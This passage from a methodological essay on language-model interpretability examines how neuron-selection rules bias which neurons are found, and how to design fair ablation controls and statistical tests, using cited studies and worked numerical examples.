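Neuroscientists call the underlying mistake pseudoreplication, treating related observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Texts written by a language model could cause the same problem less obviously, because different stories from one prompt may share a plot or stock phrases.

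Testing on held-out data also can't fix a contrast whose two sides differ in more than the concept. Li and colleagues' time neurons had a d above 2 on 1,000 pairs, so the winner's curse is negligible for them. But even if they detected only the word "Year", they would pass again on held-out pairs with new numbers.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes these two kinds of circular analysis. Circular analyses of noise produce findings that don't replicate, while circular analyses of knowledge produce findings that replicate but only restate something already known, because the researcher compared them with too weak a baseline. The paper estimates that the second kind affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. It proposes including what is already known in the baseline. For the grammar neurons, that could mean testing whether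 their activations predict the next word's part of speech better than the previous few words do.

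## How the selection rule determines what kind of neuron is found

Measuring the chosen neurons on new inputs corrects scores that were inflated by chance, but it can't reveal which neurons the search missed. Every selection rule gives higher scores to some patterns of activation than to others. If a search for number neurons finds only neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily with the number, the model may have no other kind, or the rule may have given the other kinds low scores.

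### Why linear correlation misses a peak

Suppose a neuron's activation is 20 when the prompt contains the number 20 and falls by 1 for each step away from it, reaching 1 at the number 1 and 0 at the number 40. The number completely determines the activation.

Over the numbers 1 to 40, the covariance of activation and number is −5 and the standard deviations are 11.54 and 5.79, so the linear correlation is close to zero:

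r = −5 / (11.54 × 5.79) = −0.07

The rise before 20 almost cancels the fall after it. The correlation would be exactly zero if the middle of the range were 20 instead of 20.5. With 40 prompts, about 65% of neurons unrelated to numbers would have a correlation further from zero, so ranking by correlation puts a perfectly tuned neuron below most of them. The same would happen on any new set of prompts with these numbers.

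Researchers still use this rule. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) correlated 5,120 units in one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B with two measures of task difficulty. The 50 most correlated units predicted difficulty no better than the full layer, and the paper concluded that the signal isn't concentrated in a small set. That conclusion is reasonable for units whose activation rises or falls with difficulty, but the search could easily have missed a unit that responds mainly to moderately difficult tasks. The paper repeated the selection within each training fold, which prevents double dipping, but every fold would miss the same units of this kind.

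### Number neurons in 17 models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tested how much the choice of selection rule matters. It tested four claims about parallels between language models and brains, concerning concepts, numbers, languages and geography, each in the same 17 models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and included both base and instruction-tuned versions.

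In every model, ranking feed-forward neurons by linear correlation with a number's value returned only neurons whose activations rose or fell steadily as the number increased. A second ranking used a parabola fitted to each neuron's activations, with the even and odd numbers as separate samples for fitting and testing, and kept the 30 neurons with the best held-out fit. Because a parabola can be nearly straight or have a peak, this rule can find both neurons that change steadily and neurons that peak at a particular value.

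A neuron counted as bell-shaped if a parabola fitted to its activation opened downwards, had an R² more than 0.15 above that of a straight line, and peaked between 5 and 36. Of the top 30 neurons in each model, 17% to 43% were bell-shaped in the Llama models, 13% and 27% in the two Phi models, and 17% and 40% in the two Mistral models. The smaller Gemma model had 23% and the larger one had none. Five of the seven Qwen models had none, and the other two had 3% and 10%.

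The researchers found hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons among all the well-tuned neurons in every model, including models where bell-shaped neurons made up 0% of the top 30. In those models, neurons with a steadier slope fitted better and took all 30 places.

The paper's claim that linear ranking excludes bell-shaped neurons "by construction" is slightly too strong. A neuron that passes the 0.15 test can have a linear R² of up to 0.85 (a correlation of 0.92). Such a neuron could reach the top 30 in a model with few strongly linear neurons, although none did.

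The exact shares are much less certain than the existence of bell-shaped neurons, because a parabola fits many peaks poorly. The table applies the researchers' definition to noiseless artificial neurons. The peaks follow exp(−(n − c)² / 2w²), where n is the number in the prompt, c is the number that activates the neuron most, and w is the width.

| Activation from 1 to 40 | Linear r | Parabola's R² | Gain over a line | Counts as bell-shaped? |
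|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | no |
| Peak at 20, width 10 | −0.07 | 0.94 | 0.94 | yes |
| Peak at 20, width 5 | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.65 | yes |
| Peak at 20, width 1 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | no |
| Peak at 30, width 5 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.03 | no |
| Low up to 9, high from 10 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.26 | yes |
| Wave repeating every 10 numbers | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | no |

The definition misses narrow peaks and peaks far from the middle. It also counts a neuron that only distinguishes one-digit from two-digit numbers, though that neuron's activation never comes back down. If the threshold had been 0.10, a neuron whose activation follows the logarithm of the number would also have counted as bell-shaped, because its gain is 0.12 and its parabola turns at about 34, even though its activation always rises. The researchers acknowledge that the shares depend on the cut-offs. The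 true shares could be higher or lower than reported.

Neither ranking would find a neuron that tracks the last digit, though such neurons could plausibly exist. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Feucht and colleagues that found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition in base 10. These neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat with different periods. The paper also cites work that found neurons that detect whether a number lies in a certain range.

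Comparing responses to numbers written as digits and as words suggests that some of the bell-shaped neurons respond to more than particular tokens. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, 73% to 83% of the bell-shaped neurons had a correlation above 0.5 between the two formats. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 18 in both formats, with a correlation of 0.96. The average correlations were well above those of random neurons in Phi but only modestly above them in Ministral-8B. A neuron that responds to the teens as a category could also have a high correlation, since those numbers share a first digit in one format and mostly share an ending in the other.

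### Neurons that respond and neurons that matter

The selection rule can also determine whether a search finds neurons that respond to a concept or neurons that affect the model's predictions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of choosing a verb after "key" or "keys". Many neurons may respond differently to the two nouns without influencing the model's choice of verb.

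Gradient-based scores estimate that influence. The gradient measures how much the loss (the model's prediction error) changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. Researchers can multiply the gradient by the activation, or by the difference in activation between two kinds of input, a method called attribution patching. Here are three invented neurons, scored for Chinese text.

| Neuron | Activation on Chinese | Activation on English | Size of gradient | Activation difference | Gradient × activation | Gradient × difference |
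|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each score ranks a different neuron first. Neuron A responds to Chinese but has no effect on the prediction, neuron B affects predictions but doesn't distinguish the languages, and neuron C responds to Chinese to some extent and has some effect on predictions.

The language test in the 17-model audit shows how large the consequences can be. The researchers used 44 matched sentences in each of English and Chinese, 32 to choose neurons and 12 to test them. They ranked neurons by gradient times activation, set the top ones to zero and measured the loss on both languages. Removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons raised the loss on English significantly more than on Chinese in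 only five.

They repeated the test in nine models, ranking neurons by the difference in activation between the languages. This time the Chinese and English results were each significant in seven of the nine models. By these counts the asymmetry between the languages disappears, though the paper describes it as reversing.

The asymmetry might partly reflect how easily each language is damaged. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.8 more than on English, while removing the English neurons raised the loss on English by 4.2 less than on Chinese. These differences would arise if removing either set harmed its own language by an extra 2.3 and also harmed Chinese by an extra 6.5 because Chinese is more fragile in this model (2.3 + 6.5 = 8.8 and 2.3 − 6.5 = −4.2). This would explain why a direct test of whether the damage depended on matching the neurons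 to the language succeeded in every model. The explanation assumes that the extra harm to Chinese is the same in both cases, which nobody has checked.

Twelve test sentences are also too few to show that the other 12 models have no English-selective neurons. The two rankings support the claim that some neurons matter more to one language than the other, but not that Chinese is localised and English isn't.

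### The signal and the averaging

Researchers have to decide which of a neuron's values to score. In many recent models, a neuron's output is the product of two values, the first of which is called the gate. LAPE normally uses the gate, but *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied it to the product. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so counting positive values does little to distinguish languages.

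In Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on neurons that LAPE selected from the gate harmed the intended language 23 times as much as the other languages. When LAPE selected neurons from the product instead, the same intervention produced a ratio of only 4.5. The same change in selection lowered the ratio from 274 to 194 for the paper's own rule, which compares full distributions of activations.

The sign of a neuron's activation also affects which selection rules find it. Depending on the model, 63% to 72% of the English neurons chosen by the distribution rule had a negative average activation on English text, so a rule based on positive activations would tend to miss them. Changing LAPE's 61 English neurons switched a model's output from another language into English 97% of the time, but out of English only 1% of the time. Changing neurons with negative averages switched it out of English 75% of the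 time. A researcher who used only LAPE could reasonably conclude that English neurons only control switching into English, and miss the neurons that can switch output out of it.

The way a neuron's scores are combined across tokens can also change which neurons are selected. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) scored each neuron in Gemma 3 12B at every token and kept the highest score. Averaging the scores instead shifted the selected neurons mainly to the first and last layers. The paper uses the highest score because many tokens carry no cultural information. That is a sensible reason, but with either method, the distribution of selected neurons across layers reflects how the scores were combined.

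### Relation-specific neurons

A rule can also fail because the concept is too broad. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, regardless of the company. They studied 12 relations in two Llama-2 models, ranked neurons by average precision and kept the top 3,000 for each relation. Disabling these neurons usually lowered accuracy on new facts involving the same relation, but the drop was moderate for product_company, the relation between a product and its maker.

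Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) re-examined the method in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They found that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, so a fixed 3,000 can be too many for some relations and too few for others. Scoring neurons by a different internal signal also changed the results. They attributed the weak product_company result to the relation mixing different kinds of product. Disabling neurons for a narrower relation, car_company, had a substantially stronger effect.

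Average precision makes this explanation plausible. Suppose cars are a third of the products in a category, and one neuron responds perfectly to cars and at random to everything else. If there are four prompts about other relations for every prompt about a product, as in Liu and colleagues' data, the neuron's average precision is about 0.54. It would be 1 in a search for car makers alone. In a search over the whole category, a neuron that responds weakly to every product can therefore outrank one that responds perfectly to cars.

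Narrowing a category after a weak result is another form of selection. If researchers try cars, phones, software and drinks and report the one with the largest effect, the winner's curse applies to that effect. Hirlimann and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. The explanation would be stronger if they predicted which other categories should be split and then found larger effects after splitting them.

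### Agreement between ranking methods

When selection rules pick out different neurons, one approach is to favor the neurons that most of the rules select. In 2023, Fan and colleagues proposed using this agreement to judge six ranking methods without knowing the right answer. They scored each method by how much its top neurons in BERT and two similar models overlapped with those of the other methods.

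Ranking by the difference between average activations agreed most with the other methods. For parts of speech in BERT, its average Jaccard similarity with them was 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the elastic net, 0.24 for L1, 0.09 for the Gaussian classifier and 0.02 for random neurons.

Agreement with the other methods measures how typical a method is, and methods can agree because they miss the same neurons. Three of the six were the same linear classifier with different penalties, although L2 often disagreed with the other two. The difference in averages also detects a shift in the mean. These methods tend to miss a neuron that has the same average with and without a concept but varies much more when the concept is present, while a Gaussian classifier can use it. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence against the Gaussian ranking, although the Gaussian classifier's tendency to memorise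 words is a separate reason for caution. Fan and colleagues warned that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a different one.

A vote among linear correlation, a t-test on the slope and a linear probe would usually reject a neuron whose activation peaks at the number 20, because all three methods are linear. Adding more linear methods would increase agreement without improving accuracy.

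Agreement between methods is more informative when they differ in form. Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by gradient times activation on arithmetic prompts. Their top 40 contained 60.7% to 93.3% of the arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found from the directions in which neurons write to the residual stream. Both methods are designed to find neurons that affect the answer, so their agreement is good evidence that the shared neurons do so, but little evidence about how those neurons' activations vary with the number.

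### A result with no selected neurons

For one task in the audit, the researchers selected no neurons. They gave each model the names of 45 cities and trained a linear probe with an L2 penalty to predict latitude and longitude from the residual stream. On held-out cities, R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 in all 17 models and close to zero with shuffled labels. They argue that the result was consistent across models because the task required no neuron selection, intervention or choice of settings.

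This is partly right, because a probe on the whole residual stream can combine thousands of weak signals, so the result doesn't depend on which single units happen to align with geography. But the probe's layer and penalty were still chosen by accuracy on held-out data. The claim based on the map is also weaker than the others, since it is only that geographical information is present in linear form. A probe that recognised only a city's continent would beat a shuffled-label baseline, and in Pythia the word vectors alone were enough for a rough map.

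In the audit, researchers selected each model's number neuron from a very large pool, yet in all 17 models that neuron had a strong linear correlation with the number on held-out inputs. This counts against the idea that findings are consistent because they avoid selection. Selection undermined the claim that number neurons are always monotonic, meaning that they only rise or only fall, but not the claim that neurons with a strong linear correlation exist.

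I think the more useful distinction is between claims that one example can establish and claims about all the neurons of some kind.

### When rules disagree

Finding different neurons with a second rule refutes any general statement that depended on the first rule finding everything, such as "number neurons are monotonic" or "English has few neurons". It doesn't refute the first list, because the monotonic number neurons are still there after fitting a parabola reveals bell-shaped ones.

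Other disagreements arise because the rules measure different properties. A neuron can respond strongly to Chinese without affecting predictions. An activation rule correctly includes such a neuron, while a gradient rule correctly leaves it out. It is therefore a mistake to call both rules' selections "Chinese neurons" and ask which is correct.

Some disagreement between selection rules is only noise. In the mouse recordings analysed with INTENSE, an older method also identified 60% of the place cells INTENSE found (neurons active when the animal is in a particular place), and 94% of the 100 most significant ones. The two methods mostly disagreed about weak cells near the cut-off. A researcher can check for such noise by applying one rule to each half of the data and comparing the two lists. If those lists overlap by 50%, an overlap of 45% between different rules is little evidence that the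 rules differ.

### Choosing a second rule

Before a search, researchers can apply their selection rule to artificial neurons like those in the table, with realistic noise added, to learn which shapes it misses. They should report those shapes with the results, because finding no peaked neurons, for example, is only weak evidence that none exist if the rule would have missed them.

The second rule should have a different form from the first. For numbers, one option is to use several prompts for each number and measure how much of the variation in activation is between numbers rather than among prompts for the same number. This test makes no assumption about the shape of the relation, so it can detect peaks, steps and waves. It is less sensitive to simple relations, though, so it is better to use it alongside a linear test than to replace one with the other. With ten prompts for each of 40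 numbers, a straight-line relation that accounts for 5% of a neuron's variation would pass a linear test at the 0.05 level more than 99% of the time, but would pass this test only about 60% of the time.

INTENSE uses mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent, so in principle it can detect any relation. However, INTENSE estimates mutual information with a Gaussian copula, which on a single raw variable mostly detects rising or falling relations. The software therefore first converts each type of variable to a suitable form.

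If the first selection rule used activations, the second could use gradients when the claim is about importance. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) treats its gradient ranking as a "hypothesis generator", which seems right for activation rankings too.

The main claim should be one that both rules support, but the neurons chosen by both are not necessarily the whole group. In the comparison of language-neuron rules, the 989 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B chosen by both rules were the most selective. Intervening on them harmed the intended language about 200 times as much as other languages, compared with 75 times for neurons chosen only by the distribution rule and 5 times for those chosen only by LAPE. Yet intervening on the neurons chosen only by the distribution rule did slightly more total harm to the intended language than intervening on the shared ones. Because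 the shared list omits any neuron that either rule misses, researchers should also publish the neurons found by only one rule and name that rule.

They should also choose both rules before seeing the results. Trying eight rules and reporting only the two that agree best makes the agreement look stronger than it is.

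## Testing whether the selected neurons matter to the model

Neurons that respond to a concept may have no effect on the model's output, for example because later layers don't use their activations. Ablation tests this by removing those neurons and measuring how much worse the model performs on a task that requires the concept.

Removing almost any units may lower accuracy somewhat, so the researcher should also remove a comparable control set and test both removals on a second task that doesn't need the concept. The invented example below shows drops in accuracy in percentage points.

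| Units removed | Concept's task | Other task |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12 | 3 |
| Control | 2 | 2 |

Removing the selected units lowers the score on the concept's task by 10 points more than removing the control units does, and the score on the other task by 1 point more. About 9 points of the drop are therefore specific to the concept. If removing the selected units had also lowered the score on the other task by 12 points, the model would depend on them, but not specifically for this concept.

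### The language localizer

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this comparison to 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded every residual-stream coordinate after each layer, ran a t-test on each one between sentences and non-words, and kept the 1% with the highest t-values. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was 1,310 of 131,072 coordinates.

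They then removed these units from ten of the models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random units from the remaining 99%, using three random sets per model. Of their three benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests language understanding more broadly.

Phi-3.5 Mini normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so without the random units, but it produced "AME.AME and:ough" without the language units.

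The table gives average scores over ten models, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The last two columns come from similar experiments on reasoning and theory of mind, with a partly different set of ten models.

| Units removed | Language benchmarks | MATH (reasoning) | ToMi (theory of mind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 37.5 | 64.9 |
| Top 1% for that ability | 44.8 | 34.3 | 60.0 |
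| Random 1% | 70.9 | 35.7 | 60.1 |

Removing the language units lowered scores by 28.5 points, compared with 2.4 for random units. Removing only the top 0.125% still lowered scores by about 12 points, compared with 0.3 for random units.

The effect of removing a model's language units doesn't show that the units are specific to language. Without them, six of the ten models scored between 49% and 56% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, so those models may have stopped working altogether. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. They found that the units were less active for equations and C++ code than for sentences, but this doesn't show whether the model needs the units to process equations or code. A test of specificity could compare how much removing the units raises the model's prediction error on English prose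 and on code, since neither measurement needs verbal instructions.

### What the p-values compare

AlKhamissi and colleagues report that removing 0.125% of units gave a d of 0.8 and a p-value below 5⁻⁴³ for the language units, and a d of 0.1 and a p-value of 2⁻⁴ for the random units. They probably mean 5 × 10⁻⁴³ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, in which case removing random units also caused a significant drop.

Each p-value appears to come from comparing damaged models with intact ones, but the conclusion requires a test of whether removing the language units did more damage than removing the random units. The first p-value is also too small to come from ten models. With a d of 0.8, a p-value that small would require a few hundred observations, so the test presumably treats each subtask or question as a separate observation. Scores from the same model are not independent, because removing a crucial unit can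 lower all of them at once.

A better test treats each model as one observation and compares its score without the language units to its score without the random units. When 1% of units were removed, all ten models scored lower without the language units, by 11 to 36 points. The average difference was 26 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 32. This interval is somewhat too narrow because some of the models are closely related, but the conclusion that the language units matter more than random ones is secure.

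### Reasoning and theory of mind

The same comparison gives much weaker results for the other two abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected reasoning units by contrasting 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones, and theory-of-mind units by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or signs. They tested the reasoning units on MATH, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the theory-of-mind units on ToMi, which asks where a character will look for an object.

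On MATH, removing the reasoning units lowered the score by 1.4 points more than removing random units did, with a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 3.7. On ToMi, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered the score by 0.2 points more, with an interval of about −3.6 to 3.9.

Some of the drops on ToMi may have little to do with theory of mind. Removing Phi-3.5 Mini's theory-of-mind units lowered its accuracy on false-belief questions from 51% to 18% but raised its accuracy on true-belief questions from 86% to 98%. The model had apparently started to give the object's current location regardless of what the character knew. Removing random units had almost exactly the same effect.

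AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that only three models have specialised units for reasoning and only four have them for theory of mind, and they report significant effects for these groups. But they appear to have formed the groups from the models that showed the effect, which is double dipping. Even if the selected units were no different from random ones in any model, the three largest of ten differences would average about one standard deviation above zero.

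With only ten stories on each side, about 1% of unrelated units would have a d above 1.1 by chance, enough to fill the whole selection. The weak result could therefore mean that the localizer found the wrong units.

### Testing the localizer against stronger controls

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the reasoning and theory-of-mind experiments on 11 language models and five models that also process images, all with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same contrasts but more benchmarks, three for each ability. They compared the effects of removing the 1% of units with the highest t, the 1% with the lowest t, and a random 1%, drawn 15 times for each model.

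Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than removing the control units on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the bottom units caused a significantly larger drop than removing either the top or the random units. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer caused a larger drop than removing the theory-of-mind units.

The last comparison is the most informative because both sets come from the same selection rule. It is strong evidence that this localizer doesn't find units specific to theory of mind. It doesn't rule out the existence of such units, because the localizer relied on only ten stories per side.

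The result for the bottom units is easier to explain than Jamaa and colleagues suggest. They describe these units as the least involved in the task, but uninvolved units should have t-values close to zero. The lowest t-values are negative, which means these units were more active in the control condition. The control condition for the arithmetic localizer is easy arithmetic, and a unit that responds to easy sums could plausibly matter for mathematics.

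The tests could also have missed moderate effects. With 11 models, a paired t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 0.94 times its standard deviation across models. With five models, as on the two benchmarks with images, the average has to be about 1.7 times the standard deviation. The models also had to answer with a letter, so removing units that help with the answer format could lower accuracy on any of the benchmarks.

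### Building a fair control

Random units from anywhere in the model are a weak control because they differ from the selected units in more than their response to the concept. A fair control set should have the same number of units as the selected set, drawn from the same layers and with activations of similar size.

Matching layers matters because selected units are often concentrated in a few layers, and some layers are more fragile than others. To match both layer and activation size, the researcher can sort each layer's units into ten groups by average absolute activation, then draw from each group as many unselected units as it has selected ones.

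Ablation usually sets activations to zero, so its effect depends on how large a unit's activation is. If a unit's activation is 21 with the concept and 19 without it, setting it to zero changes it by about 20, although the concept changes it by only 2. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that zeroing can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Performance may then drop because later layers receive unusual input rather than because information was lost.

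Setting the unit to its average of 20 is a smaller change, because it removes only the difference between 21 and 19. For this form of ablation, the control units should match the selected ones in how much their activations vary, because that determines how much the ablation changes. A third option, activation patching, replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another real input, such as one without the concept.

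A few units with unusually large activations can have a huge effect. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed a random 0.5% of Gemma-2B's units, the average language score fell by 0.8 points, but when they removed a random 1%, it fell by 9.5. One of the three random 1% sets may well have included a few units that are essential to the model. If so, that set alone did nearly as much damage as the language units.

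When the selected units come from the residual stream, they may include the same coordinate in ten or twenty consecutive layers. Zeroing one coordinate in twenty layers is different from zeroing twenty unrelated coordinates, so a matched control would zero other coordinates in the same layers.

Units that respond reliably to anything at all may matter more to the model than typical units, and even a well-matched random set doesn't control for this. The researcher should therefore apply the same selection rule to other concepts, as Jamaa and colleagues did with arithmetic.

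### How many random sets are enough

The researcher can test whether the selected set is unusual in one model by ranking its drop among the drops from random sets. The p-value is again (1 + k) / (B + 1), where B is the number of random sets and k is the number of those that cause at least as large a drop as the selected set.

| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.0625 |
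| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

If the selected set were no different from three random sets, it would still do the most damage a quarter of the time, or in two or three of ten models on average. Finding three models with apparent reasoning units and four with apparent theory-of-mind units is therefore unsurprising, unless the effects are much larger than the differences between random sets.

Three random sets per model can still be enough for a claim about models in general. With ten independent models, the probability that the selected set would by chance do more damage than all three random sets in every model is about one in a million. The language localizer's result is convincing because it is large and consistent across models.

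Researchers could also assume that the drops from random sets follow a bell curve. To reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the selected set's drop would then have to be about five standard deviations from the random sets' average with three random sets, but only about 2.2 with 19. This assumption is doubtful if one random set in three can wreck the model, as may have happened with Gemma-2B.

### Testing the difference

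As with differences between layers, two drops in accuracy don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose removing the selected units lowers accuracy by 3 points (p = 0.01) and removing the control units lowers it by 1.5 (p = 0.21), each with a standard error of 1.2. If the two drops have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them also has a p-value of 0.21.

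The drop in performance from removing the selected neurons is usually correlated with the drop from removing a random set, because both are measured on the same questions. The researcher should therefore compare the two damaged models question by question, which is more precise than comparing their averages but accounts only for the choice of questions. With 10,000 questions and one random set, the p-value could be tiny just because removing that particular set did little harm. A convincing test needs many random sets as well as many questions.

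To establish specificity, the researcher has to test whether the extra damage is larger on the concept's task than on the other task. In the invented example, it was 10 points on the concept's task and 1 point on the other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports a test of this kind on Chinese and English neurons. The other task should have a similar baseline accuracy, because a model that already scores close to chance on it can't get much worse.

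### Using different inputs for the ablation

The ablation task should use different inputs from those used to select the units, because the winner's curse can affect ablation results too. The bias is clearest when units are selected by ablation. Suppose a researcher removes 1,000 units one at a time and measures each drop in performance with a standard error of 1 point. Even if none of the units has any effect, the ten largest drops will average more than 2.5 points. Selecting units by activation usually causes less bias, but units that happen to distinguish particular sentences may also affect the model's answers on those sentences more than on new ones.

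AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate benchmarks. Gao and colleagues did not fully avoid it for their hallucination neurons, since they chose the penalty partly based on its effect on TriviaQA.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the localizer to BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In seven models, they used half of the pairs to select the top 1% of units for each phenomenon, then removed those units and tested on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 when they removed random units.

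The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but the other five models averaged only 3.9, and DeepSeek's drop was just 0.76. Setting activations to their average instead of zero still had a larger effect for the selected neurons than for random units, so the result doesn't depend on zeroing.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected units separately on each half of the pairs. They found that the two lists overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% when they randomly labeled some grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". But phenomena with more consistent lists did not show significantly larger drops after ablation, so how reliably units responded to a concept was a poor guide to how much they mattered to the model.

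Their data would allow a stronger control. For each phenomenon, they could remove the units selected for the other 66, one set at a time. With all 66 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.015. They would have to leave out closely related phenomena, since some pairs share most of their units.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used BLiMP both to select grammar neurons in small bilingual models and to measure the effect of removing them. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy by up to 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. If the two steps used the same sentence pairs, the 3% could be too high.

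### Stable rankings can still be wrong

Ablation can also test methods for ranking units. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods in five models. The units were rows of the models' weight matrices, and each row produces one number in an attention or feed-forward block. If a ranking is good, removing its lowest-ranked rows should do little harm.

The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column is the correlation between rankings based on 8 texts and rankings based on 128. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Relevance propagation, like integrated gradients, estimates how much each row contributes to the prediction.

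| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weights × activations | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Both of the above combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. Removing the rows they placed lowest made the model's predictions worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Average activation measures how active a row is, not how differently it responds to two kinds of input, so this isn't a direct test of localizers. But it does show that a stable ranking can place rows low even when the model's predictions depend heavily on them.

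Eswar and colleagues also ran controls that removed random rows while keeping the number in each layer the same as for a given method. This separates the effect of choosing layers from the effect of choosing rows within them, which a control that ignored layers could not do. For integrated gradients, the control's perplexity was 1,301, much worse than the method's own 98, so the method's choice of rows within layers was useful. For relevance propagation, the control's perplexity was 459, better than the method's own 830. On this measure, relevance propagation chose rows within layers worse than random, and its advantage over cruder methods came from its choice of layers.

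### When ablation misses a real role

Neurons may matter to the model even if removing them has no effect, because other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose ten neurons each respond to a concept with a d of 1 and independent noise, and the model adds up their activations to decide whether the concept is present. It will be right about 94% of the time. Setting any one neuron to its average activation lowers this to about 93%, setting five lowers it to 87%, and setting all ten lowers it to 50%, which is chance.

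*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that removing several French features together from Gemma 2 2B increased the model's prediction error for French more than their separate effects would suggest. It found no such synergistic effect for other languages.

Different selection methods can also find different sets whose removal has the same effect. In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation selected largely different rows. Removing either set produced refusals, while removing layer-matched random sets did not, so neither selected set can be the only one that matters.

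A test can also miss a real role for the selected units if the model has little accuracy to lose. Three of the ten models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested on MATH scored below 30% when intact, where guessing gives 25%. On ToMi, three models scored between 48% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. With these models left out, the extra damage from the selected units is still small, at 1.9 points on MATH and −0.3 on ToMi.

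To check for redundancy, researchers can remove increasingly large groups of selected units and compare the effects with those of removing matched control groups of the same size. If the selected units share a role, the difference should widen as the groups grow, until they are so large that removing either one breaks the model. Researchers can also repeat the search in the damaged model to see whether other units still respond to the concept, then remove those too.

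Another approach is to keep the selected units and replace the activations of all the others with activations from inputs without the concept. This tests whether the selected units are sufficient, while ablation, as Hanna and colleagues point out, tests whether they are necessary. If two groups of neurons are interchangeable, either group alone could be enough for the task, even though removing it from the intact model would have no effect.
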